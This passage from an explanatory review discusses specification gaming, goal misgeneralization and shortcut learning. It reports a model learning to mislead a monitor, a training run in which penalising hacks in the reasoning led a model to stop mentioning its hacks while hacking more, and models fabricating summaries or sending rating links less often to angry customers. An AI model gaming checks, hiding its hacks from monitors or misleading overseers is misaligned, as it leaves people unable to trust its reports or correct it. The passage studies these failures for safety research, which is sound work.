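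*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites a related method by Trinh and colleagues, in which an agent detects unfamiliar situations and accepts a penalty to ask an expert. This could help where no training level distinguishes the goals. But a level with a moved coin has the same walls and monsters as any other, so an agent might not recognise it as unfamiliar.

An ensemble also can't expose a flaw that all its members share, so it helps least when the inductive bias towards the wrong rule is strongest. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin always at the end of the level, and the agents generally ignored the coin when it was moved. An ensemble of such agents would mostly have agreed to run past it. If each training run independently had a 95% chance of learning the wrong goal, five runs would all learn it 77% of the time. If the chance were 50%, all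 five would learn it only 3% of the time.

Wong and colleagues found something similar in three runs where a model learned to mislead one monitor. That monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other monitors not used in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Consulting all four would have caught some additional cheats, but many of their errors overlapped.

Flawed feedback is the clearest case of a flaw that all the reward models in an ensemble would share. Models trained on the single-camera ratings would all have given high scores to the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball, because it had fooled all the raters. An ensemble is more likely to have helped with the Pong agent. Its reward model was trained on correct ratings that included no endless rallies, and several such models might well have given those rallies different scores.

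It would help to look for different rules on purpose, as Armstrong and colleagues did with two candidate rewards for CoinRun, instead of relying on random starting points to produce them.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

A remedy for one failure can cause another. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

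In results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in hacking-related terms is therefore not enough to show that the penalty worked.

If those signs reflect the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model mention a smaller share of its hacks, though it compares only two runs.

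The new failure was specification gaming. The designers wanted models to take fewer shortcuts, but a model could also avoid the penalty by writing less about them. Its reward would have improved, but people monitoring it would have lost information, because they often rely on what a model writes in its reasoning.

According to passages that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its monitors and instead uses their findings to repair weak training environments. This removes loopholes without giving the model a reason to hide that it exploits them, but it is slower because someone has to understand and fix each problem. Penalizing only the outputs, and not the reasoning, may still make the reasoning less open, as it did in work that Wong and colleagues cite.

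### Larger and more capable models

Greater capability helps a model find loopholes, which increases specification gaming, but it also makes honest solutions more achievable, which reduces it. Evidence for the first effect comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who built eight tasks that a model could game. In one, the model had to summarise an empty file and could pass a loose automatic check by inventing a summary. In another, a customer-service bot could send its rating link less often to angry customers.

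Specification gaming increased after reinforcement learning for reasoning in all four pairs of open models compared, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. The larger increase on coding tasks may reflect habits that training rewarded, since much of that training involves code. Part of the increase may also come from greater competence, because the models before this training sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

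Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed the tasks more at high effort than at low, but the error ranges overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models did so at least as often with no reasoning, so longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the main cause.

Some instructions helped without retraining. Telling models to skip tasks they couldn't complete reduced invented summaries to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still produced them 7% of the time. The same kind of permission worked less well on coding problems with a wrong test. Forbidding the specific cheat reduced gaming for nearly all models, though developers can only forbid cheats they have thought of. Instructions can't help an X-ray classifier that takes only images as input.

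More capable models don't have to cheat more. In the Gray Swan results that TechRadar reported in December 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest rates, although the ranking can't show which changes in training were responsible. Gao and colleagues also compared two chatbots of different sizes and found no more over-optimisation in the larger one.

For shortcut learning, more varied data is a more promising remedy than a larger network alone. Varied data can break a correlation, and the pathology models with more training data tended to be more robust. But the largest OLMo-2 model relied on sentence patterns much as the smallest did.

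There is less evidence about how scale affects goal misgeneralization, because the clearest experiments used small agents in simple games. A more capable agent can do more harm with a wrong goal, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* argues that capability can also help the remedy, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding or inventing the rare levels that expose the goal. Wong and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that capability also helps judges. The more capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although the researchers tested only four judges.
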